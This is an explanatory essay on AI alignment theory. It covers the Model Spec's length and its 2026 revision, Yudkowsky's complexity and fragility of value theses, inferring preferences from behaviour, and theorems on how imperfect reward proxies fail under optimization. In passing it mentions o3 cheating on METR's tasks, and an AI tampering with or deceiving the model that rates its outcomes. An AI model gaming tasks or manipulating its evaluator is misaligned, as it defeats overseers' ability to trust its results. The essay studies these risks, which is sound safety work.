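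Some evidence concerns the number of values rather than the number of rules. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving language models a ranking of 16 values they had endorsed made their choices in moral dilemmas match that ranking more closely. The ranking rarely helped and often made the match worse. The paper cites earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. The trend suggests that longer lists are harder for models to follow. But the values and dilemmas also differed between these experiments, and a model's failure to follow a ranking doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

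### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that smarter models, which take more consequential actions, must understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. This would let them use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

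A year earlier, OpenAI had explained why it included so many detailed defaults. A model could in theory work out some of them from higher principles, but OpenAI thought that doing so during a conversation would be impractical and make behaviour less predictable. The revision relies more on the model's judgment, at least on matters of style. This can shorten the document without simplifying the objective, because the model has to supply what the text leaves out.

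The revision was only partly a move from rules to values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style but added guidance on context, oversight and human agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command was essentially unchanged and that there were several new pages on context alone. The revision may therefore have shortened the document only a little, if at all.

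Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict, so the document still has to settle trade-offs between them. Many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases, so they add length without removing much ambiguity.

Removing style rules probably did little to reduce contradictions either. Deleting every guideline in OpenAI's August version would have removed a fifth of the pairs within levels, but none of the five contradictions that Xie and colleagues confirmed.

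Newsroom America's summary of the announcement mentions no measurement of defects before and after the revision. OpenAI said that its models don't yet fully reflect the new text and that it would share results from new training methods later. Comparing models from before and after the change would mix the effect of the document with the effect of those methods. Running VeriSpec on both texts would avoid that problem, and the August results already cover one of them. The count should exclude the five reported contradictions, because OpenAI knew about them and may have fixed them regardless of the new document's length.

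## Human values and description length

The Model Spec uses about 40,000 words to describe how one company's models should behave, and it relies on readers already knowing what people mean by "harm". An objective that covered everything people care about, written for a machine that understood none of it, would presumably be far longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that this length makes it very hard to give a powerful AI system a safe goal.

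### The complexity-of-value thesis

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. They have a device that brings about whatever outcome they specify but doesn't understand English. They give it a photograph of their mother and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air. If they forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

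Further conditions would have to cover burns, trauma, the family dog and other people's lives. Yudkowsky concludes that the Kolmogorov complexity of a person's judgments is finite but not small, and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky addresses people who hear about the problem of building safe superintelligent AI and propose a simple design they think will suffice. He recommends having the AI learn human values in detail instead.

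Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a web page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2016, states the thesis most fully. It argues that an AI that must do the right thing without consulting people further would need preferences that contain a lot of information, and that any simple goal offered as sufficient is "almost certainly wrong".

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI whose only goal was happiness might give people a little freedom if that made them happier, but with enough power it would produce more happiness by creating huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness.

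Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning is different because it has a core of a few simple rules, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why people whose ancestors evolved to find fruit can also work out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that handles familiar moral problems well may still fail on a new one.

Yudkowsky also offers a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than one in 10²³ can be shortened by even ten bytes. But this applies to strings drawn at random, and human values come from evolution and culture, which produce patterns. A short rule can also generate a long list, such as the list of prime numbers. The counting argument is therefore a reason to expect evidence from anyone who proposes a simple rule for human values, but it doesn't prove that no such rule exists.

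### From a long objective to a misstated one

The argument from the length of human values to the failure of written goals has five steps:

1. No short program gives every outcome the value that people would give it.
2. Any short goal therefore disagrees with human values about some outcomes. Otherwise, it would be the short program that the first step rules out.
3. People who give an AI a goal will write a short one, or a long one that contains mistakes.
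4. A powerful AI that pursues this goal will bring about outcomes where the disagreement is serious.
5. The goal is therefore wrong, in the sense that pursuing it loses most of what people value.

The third step, from "long" to "will be misstated", is a claim about how people supply goals, and it holds best when they write them by hand. People routinely copy films of billions of bits without losing a single bit. They can also have a computer learn something that nobody could write down. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky compares specifying worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats, and calls both impossible. Computers now recognise cats easily because they learned from labelled pictures.

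Yudkowsky accepts this point and concludes that AI systems will have to learn complex values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares starts from the same worry, that a formal specification may fit human intentions poorly, and discusses open problems in learning values from labelled data.

An objective's length can also lead to mistakes when a system learns the objective from labeled examples. An objective of 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, and a label that picks between two options conveys at most one bit, so a system that starts with no relevant knowledge needs at least 8,000 labels. Yudkowsky worries that the labels might never settle some of the bytes. If 50 bytes remain open, about 10¹²⁰ different objectives fit the data equally well. A longer objective has more bytes that could remain open, but how many do also depends on which examples people label and what the system already knows.

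Simple objectives can have the same problem. One commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of that goal. Yudkowsky replied that a problem remains even for modest tasks, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars. The task has a short description, but judging its side effects requires considering many other things people value.

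A goal with a short description might also be good enough even if human values need a long one. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues this for cases where only some values keep adding worth as resources grow. Suppose ten values are worth at most 10 points each, while an eleventh can reach a million. If the points are added, an AI that pursues only the eleventh value loses at most 100 points out of 1,000,100. If they are multiplied, leaving out one value can lose everything, because a zero for that value makes the total zero.

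Under the Arbital page's formal condition, the thesis is true if nobody can reliably find a short specification that leads an AI to achieve enough of the possible value. By that definition, "human values are complex" means that short goals fail, so it can't also explain why they fail. To use length as a predictor of failure, researchers would have to measure length independently of failure.

### Bounds from genomes and language models

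People have tried to bound the description length of human values by comparing it with things of known size. One argument is that evolution put the source of human values in the genome, so a description of them must be shorter than the genome. Another is that a language model that judges outcomes as people do must contain a description of their values, so that description can be no longer than the model. The table gives rough sizes, with a page of Python and the Model Spec for comparison.

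| Object | Approximate bits | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One page of Python (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | Nearly everything, if the thesis is right |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | 1.9 million | The meanings of its words, and values that don't concern AI behaviour |
| Human genome (3.1 billion letters) | 6.2 billion | Culture, experience, and the cell that reads the genome |
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters of 16 bits) | 64 billion | Whatever the model gets wrong |

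The genome is at best a bound on what people inherit. Identical twins who grow up in different countries can disagree about religion, duty and politics, so the genome alone doesn't determine a person's values. It also needs machinery to read it, so a program that computed values from the genome would have to describe a fertilised cell, simulate its growth into a brain, and supply the experiences that shaped that brain. Even if the laws of chemistry are short to write down, the relevant parts of a lifetime's experience may take a long description.

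A language model includes much of what people have written about their culture, and a short program can run it. The combined size of the model and the program is therefore an upper bound on the description length of the model's value judgments. The bound is very loose because the model's weights also store chemistry, football results and much else unrelated to values. Describing a person's judgments also requires correcting the model where the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the model's errors follow no pattern, the corrections take about 0.47 bits per question, or 470,000 bits for a million questions.

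Both measures give upper bounds, but the thesis requires a lower bound. Yudkowsky claims that Frankena's list won't fit on a page of Python. The genome is about 250,000 times as long as that page, so the range between the two limits would be enormous even if both were sound.

### Short descriptions that point to people

A description can be short if it points to human values instead of listing them. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky describes one such wish, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and says it is safe only if the genie already shares the wisher's standards. The Arbital thesis covers only "non-meta" goals, so it allows for an AI that asks about ambiguities, or one that works out what people would want if they knew more.

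Yudkowsky replies that someone still has to specify the pointer. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that telling an AI to compute what is "right" isn't enough, because the programmers need to supply a question it can compute. In 2017 another Arbital page, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), said that a rule for deriving values from evidence was plausibly much shorter than the values themselves. It added that nobody had yet made a formal proposal that survived criticism.

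Some short descriptions would be useless in practice. Yudkowsky imagines a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with 100 states that replays evolution until it finds a species similar to humans. A two-symbol machine of this size takes only about 1,700 bits to write down. Yudkowsky excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so if this machine existed, human values would have low Kolmogorov complexity. The thesis is therefore about short descriptions that people could find and safely run.

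### Why simplicity can't identify what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an obvious pointer, "whatever this person's behaviour shows that they want", is incomplete. They suppose that an AI already knows what a person would do in every situation and explains this behaviour with a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives the value of each action to the person. The planner, which includes the person's biases, turns any reward into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R produces what the person does.

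Suppose someone eats salad for lunch and crisps in the evening. A friend might say that this person prefers salad but grabs the nearest food when tired. On that account, the reward R is 1 for salad and 0 for crisps, and the planner picks the best option at lunch and the nearest one, the crisps, in the evening.

Both the reward and the planner can be reversed. The reversed reward, −R, is −1 for salad and 0 for crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner, −p, as one that flips the sign of any reward and then acts as p would. Given −R, it recovers 1 for salad and 0 for crisps, so, like p, it picks salad at lunch and crisps in the evening. In symbols, −p(−R) = p(R).

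The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can separate them. Three others also fit. The last column of the table shows what an AI would serve if it maximised the inferred reward.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the AI serves at lunch and in the evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad (R) | Best at lunch, nearest in the evening | Salad, salad |
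| Crisps (−R) | Worst at lunch, nearest in the evening | Crisps, crisps |
| Whatever they actually eat | Always the best | Salad, crisps |
| The opposite of what they eat | Always the worst | Crisps, salad |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these alternatives. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that the last three explanations are all close to the shortest possible. The shortest explanation that fits can already produce the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three. The proof assumes a programming language in which such steps are short.

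Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so a description of behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the irrational parts. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is weaker evidence, because a simple theory can be hard to find.

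If they are right, an AI that looks for the shortest explanation of people's behavior may adopt a wrong objective because it is short. It might conclude that people want every mistake they make. Length also doesn't measure how bad an error is, since a reward function R and its negative, −R, are almost equally long but rank every pair of options in opposite orders.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Developers who train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula already make one: that people usually choose the answer they value more. This rules out the reversed planner. The assumption takes one line to state, so the missing information can be very short.

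### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post began a long dispute about whether language models had made the thesis less important. The post separated two problems that Barnett thought MIRI researchers had considered hard: writing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. Barnett argued that the first problem was turning out easier than MIRI had expected, because OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that AI systems must learn values, because nobody can write them out by hand.

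Barnett claimed that people could now ask a model to rate an outcome and get a usable answer, which goes beyond the model having knowledge of human values somewhere inside it. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. Many readers took Barnett to be saying that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, but Barnett denied this in the post and again a year later.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 essay, saying that the complexity of human values matters because of what people need to get an AI to want, and that the essay was never about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what a victim values without wanting any of it for the victim.

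Barnett answered that a rating function would make this easier too, because an AI would need to care only about the function's output. If a language model is available, the instruction "ask the model what is good" is as short as the thermostat's one-line reward.

But "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is equally short, and few people would trust that method to guide a superintelligence. An AI might also change the ratings by tampering with the model or deceiving it. A better model also shortens the pointers to bad goals, so a shorter pointer to the good goal doesn't by itself make that goal more likely.

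Length may still make it harder to give an AI the right goal, but only under some conditions. If an AI acquired a goal at random, its chance of getting a particular 100-bit goal would be about 1 in 10³⁰, so it would almost certainly miss even a very simple goal. If people could reliably copy a goal into an AI, a billion bits would be little harder than a hundred. Length matters most between these extremes, when people can influence an AI's goals but each bit has some chance of being wrong.

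In later rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel of strong models judged that medical answers had got worse in a way the rubric score did not show. This fits Barnett's claim that models can recognise value that nobody has written down. But the experiments also used the panel's judgement to define a decline, and nobody trained a model to maximise the panel's ratings. The weak judge's errors also grew during training, which shows that a model can judge ordinary answers well enough to be useful and still be unsafe to optimise against.

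Models also don't always do what people mean. For example, o3 cheated on METR's tasks. The description length of human values can't easily explain that cheating, because the task o3 cheated on most had a very short objective.

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Barnett and Yudkowsky. He thinks AI systems with motivations unlike ours might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training, but that it is extremely dangerous to depend on this with systems smarter than people. If systems with such motivations can be safe, developers may never need a complete description of human values.

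### A length that nobody has measured

No one has measured the description length of human values, and the available bounds are too loose to replace a measurement. The thesis therefore hasn't been tested as a predictor of specification failure. Even an exact figure wouldn't be enough to test it, because human values are a single objective, and one case can't show whether failure increases with description length.

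A test would need many objectives of different lengths. Researchers could choose a language model and measure how much extra text it needs to match the judgments of, say, a hospital's ethics committee, a chess club or a family planning its meals. They could then train AI systems on equally short statements of each objective and ask the same people to judge the results. If length matters as the thesis implies, the objectives that needed the most extra text should lose the most value. The lengths would apply only to that language model, so the researchers would also have to check whether measuring with another model gives the same order.

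## The claim that small errors in values lose almost everything

Nobody knows how long a full description of human values would be, but Yudkowsky argues that even a nearly complete one could fail. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries but doesn't care whether they are real, so it never makes any real ones. Yudkowsky claims that human values have more than one part whose loss would by itself leave the future worthless, though he doesn't think every error would be this bad.

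MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists the complexity and the fragility of value as separate theses. It compares getting an AI's goals 90% right with dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him.

The comparison also shows that a fragile objective can be short. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to write down, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A digital photograph takes millions of bits and looks the same with one wrong pixel.

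### Averages and products

Suppose an outcome has 1,000 independent features, each scored from 0 to 1. If the outcome's value is the average of these scores, a system that ignores one feature loses at most 0.1% of the possible value. If the value is their product, the system can lose everything, because a single score of 0 makes the product 0. Yet the two formulas, `sum(x)/1000` and `prod(x)`, are about equally long, depend on the same 1,000 features and apply in every context.

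As the list of features grows, each one matters less in an average, but in a product each new feature is another way to lose everything, and small shortfalls compound. If every feature reaches 0.99, the average is always 0.99, but the product is 0.90 with ten features and 0.00004 with 1,000. How low a feature can fall also matters. If none could fall below 0.5, ignoring one would reduce the product by at most half.

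Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that the value of the future may behave like a product of several factors. In its simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future halves with every factor added and is about 0.03 with five.

As evidence, Forethought points to people whose lives are going well apart from chronic pain or severe depression. Their wellbeing may be much closer to a typical person's than to that of someone whose life is going well in every way. This fits a model that multiplies the different parts of a person's life together, but it could also fit one that averages them, because depression can damage friendships, work and health at the same time.

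Everyday choices don't settle the question either, because both formulas allow trades such as giving up some income for more free time. The formulas differ most when something people value disappears completely, and people have little experience of a world without, say, any novelty.

The answer also depends on what counts as losing most of the value. Forethought measures a future against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, with extinction worth 0. On this scale, a future is worth less than half of the best if a coin flip between the best and extinction would be preferable to it. Many people would probably prefer a guaranteed future of 100 billion free and happy people to that coin flip, which implies that they value this future at half of the best or more, whatever its flaws. Forethought accepts that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but argues that most plausible moral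 theories support it.

Some of those theories are fragile because of how they combine good and bad things. A theory may limit both the total value of good things and the total harm of bad things. Forethought calculates that if a theory applies the two limits separately and then subtracts the harm from the value, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things can lose half the value. If it subtracts first and then applies a single limit, a much wider range of futures comes close to the best. Both rules fit in a sentence, so the difference in fragility has little to do with their length.

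### Strong optimization and a single agent

Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people often treat as one. The central claim is that if an agent optimizes the future very intensely for slightly wrong values, the result will be worth little when judged by the right values. Another is that people who start with slightly different psychologies would still have different values after long reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. If both are true, most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless.

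Whether small errors in values lose almost everything depends on how hard the agent optimizes. An AI that wants only paperclips produces little of human value even with mild effort, but its values are very wrong. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of being helpful, harmless and honest might behave well in all ordinary situations. Its behaviour would diverge badly from what was intended only if it searched far beyond those situations for whatever best fits the distorted idea.

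Yudkowsky's examples also involve a single mind controlling the whole future. Carlsmith considers a version in which many agents share power but none has the right values. If they divide the universe and one makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the result is no better. Agents that limit one another's power might optimize less intensely, but Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that this would help. Value would be less fragile if an agent cared at least a little about what others want, because optimizing for its own values would then also serve the others' values.

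### Learned values and the chance to correct them

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace questions whether small errors would be so destructive. In the standard examples, people write down values by hand and forget something like consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different errors, and its output usually looks very much like a face. Values learned from examples might be imperfect in the same harmless way.

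Grace also points out that the standard examples assume an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people can modify it, limit its role or build new systems. The outcome then depends on whether they correct errors faster than AI gains influence. Society already contains many agents with imperfect values, such as corporations, and uses laws and social pressure to restrain them.

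One commenter replied that nobody knows how to measure the distance between a learned idea of value and the real one. Two ideas that look close to a person might be far apart in the AI's representation of the world, and two that look far apart might be close. Another reply was that fragility describes how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so it depends on which values change and on what happens next. People who agree about human values can therefore disagree about fragility if some expect a sudden takeover and others expect gradual change.

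The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a system that generates typical faces rarely shows its worst errors. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noisy patterns that people can't recognize. Learned values could likewise be accurate for typical outcomes and badly wrong about the outcome that scores highest.

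### What the fragility theorems say

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which *f* is the value of each state of the world to humans and *g* is its value to an AI agent. Researchers check that *g* is close to *f* and then deploy the agent. As the agent's optimizing power grows, the expected value of *g* never falls, and the agent becomes almost certain to reach a state where *g* is near its maximum.

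They call *g* catastrophic if unlimited optimization always drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the optimization method. They call *g* η-catastrophic if expected human value always ends at or below some level η.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. Humans value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1. All four settings start out equally likely. The agent multiplies the probability of each by e^(*k* × *g*), where *k* is its optimizing power and *g* is the value it assigns to that setting, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Expected human value falls from 0.50 with no optimization to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and 0.006 at *k* = 50.

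Cross and colleagues prove that an error in the value of a single state can be catastrophic. The proof assumes a finite number of states with values between 0 and 1, and that humans consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1) and don't value all states equally. For example, a world of 20 on/off switches has about a million states, so a proxy could value 99.9999% of them correctly and still lead to the worst one.

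Perfect settings offer some protection. If 10% of settings are perfect and the others don't all have the same value, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about more than 10% of settings. No score can exceed 1, so the crash can outscore the perfect settings only if the proxy scores all of them below 1. If the proxy could give the crash a score of 2, one error would again be enough.

These theorems do not depend on the description length of *f*. A rule such as "avoid crashes and unnecessary turns" can be short even if it applies to a million settings. A catastrophic proxy can also be nearly as short as *f*, because it can consist of *f* plus a line that gives the worst state the highest score.

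### Why a narrow error can be enough

Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose researchers test a proxy on random states and accept it if it is off by more than α in less than a share β of them. Some catastrophic proxy will pass this test however small α and β are, and whatever human values are.

The proof starts with human values and adds a narrow spike at the worst state. For example, suppose that a state is a number *x* from 0 to 1, that its value to humans is *x*, and that researchers allow errors above 0.1 in less than 1% of states. A catastrophic proxy takes four steps to build:

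1. Raise all scores below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower all scores above 0.95 to 0.95. No score changes by more than 0.05, so this passes the test.
2. Add a spike at *x* = 0, the worst state, where the score rises to 1. Make the spike 0.003 wide.
3. Add a dip at *x* = 0.5, where the score falls to 0, and make it 0.006 wide. The model requires every value function to reach both 0 and 1.
4. Check the total. Errors above 0.1 occur only in the spike and the dip, which cover at most 0.9% of states.

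The proxy's average error is only about 0.005, but its highest score is at *x* = 0, the worst state. An agent that fully optimizes the proxy ends there, although the best state was available.

The argument works for any number of dimensions, so a simple world is no safer than a complicated one in this respect. But it shows only that such a proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues note that their proxy isn't particularly natural. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, but whether that makes a given proxy likely depends on which functions count as simple for the training process.

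### When value survives an imperfect objective

If a proxy is off by at most ε in every available state, choosing the state it scores highest loses at most 2ε of true value. The proxy can score the best state up to ε too low and another state up to ε too high, so the other state can come out ahead only if its true value is within 2ε of the best. The limit on the loss therefore depends on the largest error, and the average error is a poor guide to it.

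An agent can also avoid most of the harm by optimizing less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the options. In the example with the spike, an agent that picks from the top 10% of states by proxy score would choose one in the spike only about 0.3% of the time. Its average state would be worth about 0.95, compared with 0 for the agent that optimizes fully. This works only if dangerous states are rare among the options the agent starts with.

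The third theorem concerns proxies that include every attribute humans care about but may trade them off differently than humans do. In the recommender model, by contrast, the harm came from leaving attributes out. An agent with such an all-inclusive proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. When the range of attributes is limited, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans.

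One of their examples is a restaurant that values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose the squares of the two can add up to at most 100, and neither can fall below 0. If value is the sum of the two, the best state is worth 14.1 and the worst point on the frontier 10, so even the worst proxy loses only 29%. If the attributes and limits stay the same but value is the smaller of the two plus a hundredth of their sum, the best state is worth 7.2 and the worst point on the frontier 0.1, a loss of about 99%.

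The worst proxies here make large errors in how they trade off the attributes. If value is the sum of the attributes and the proxy gives meals 10% too much weight, the loss is 0.1%. In the CARLA driving reward, by contrast, the crash penalty was too small by orders of magnitude.

With only one attribute, a proxy that always prefers more of it can't fail. A second attribute makes failure possible, but adding further attributes does not by itself make the worst point on the frontier worse.

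Unlike the systems in the model, real systems don't optimize without limit, can't reach every state of the world, and often have developers who can replace a bad objective. These differences make failure less likely than the theorems alone might suggest. But researchers in the model have a guarantee about errors across all states, which real developers usually lack.

### Rare but enormous errors

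Developers usually train chatbots with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty should keep a chatbot from giving strange answers that a reward model overrates. Cross and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), in which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study when the penalty fails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

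The result depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if this happens slowly enough (a heavy tail), a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to its starting point and giving answers that are no better on average. If it happens quickly (a light tail) and the errors are unrelated to an answer's true value, relaxing the penalty can lead to much better answers.

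The table illustrates this with two made-up reward models that each overrate answers by 1.5 points on average. In the one with a heavy tail, the chance of an error above *x* points is 1/*x*³. In the other, errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. The last column shows the KL divergence from raising the frequency of answers with errors above *x* points to 1%.

| How rare the answers are | Error, light tail | Error, heavy tail | KL divergence |
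| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a billion | 31 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a billion billion | 62 | 1,000,000 | 0.36 |

Giving the rarest of these answers 1% of the time adds only about 0.6 points to the average reward with the light tail, but about 10,000 points with the heavy tail, for the same KL divergence. Almost no penalty could outweigh the larger gain, although the chatbot's answers are no better than before. A developer who tested a thousand typical answers could hardly tell the two reward models apart, because their average errors are equal and their largest errors among those answers would probably be similar.

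Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is some evidence against the most extreme kind of failure in those models, but it doesn't rule out heavy tails in other rewards.

### Small errors in explaining behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behaviour. Because behaviour alone can't show what they want, researchers have to assume a model of how people choose. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate show that arbitrarily small errors in this model can lead to very different inferred rewards.

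One such error is a slightly wrong discount factor. Suppose a person values a point at the next step 99% as much as a point now. They are indifferent to a deal that gives them 990 points now and takes away 1,000 at the next step. An AI that assumes 98% instead can explain this indifference by inferring that the deal gives 980 points now. At the person's true discount factor, the inferred deal loses 10 points. If their other preferences are worth only a point or two, this error outweighs all of them.

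Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can have this effect if the deal is large enough. With a million points at stake, assuming 98.999% instead of 99% also produces an error of 10 points. The AI would still predict the person's choices correctly as long as it kept using its own discount factor. The harm comes when someone uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor.

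This is a worst case, because the AI might infer a reward without this problem. But a developer who checks only whether the inferred reward predicts the person's behaviour wouldn't notice the difference. The person's real preferences can be very simple, so the failure doesn't require a complex objective.

### Measuring fragility in advance

Random tests can find common errors but will usually miss very rare ones. If a proxy is badly wrong in 0.3% of states, 1,000 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it is wrong in one state in a billion, the same tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, yet a strong optimizer might still find that state.

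Measuring the distance between a proxy and the true reward has given mixed results. STARC distances tracked regret well, but the distance used in BIRD hardly predicted how well robots performed.

A more promising approach is to optimize a proxy hard in a simulator and have people judge the results before using the proxy in the real world. The BIRD researchers' ratings of simulated humanoids are an example. This checks for errors where the proxy's score is highest, which is where an optimizer is most likely to find them. It can still miss errors that only a stronger optimizer would reach.

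Researchers could use the same approach to separate fragility from length. They could write pairs of objectives that are about equally long and use the same variables, where one averages the variables and the other multiplies them. They could then introduce the same small errors into both, train equally strong agents on the flawed versions and compare how much value is lost. This experiment can't be run on human values as a whole, because no simulator can show the futures that an AI might choose, and people would struggle to judge those futures even if one could.
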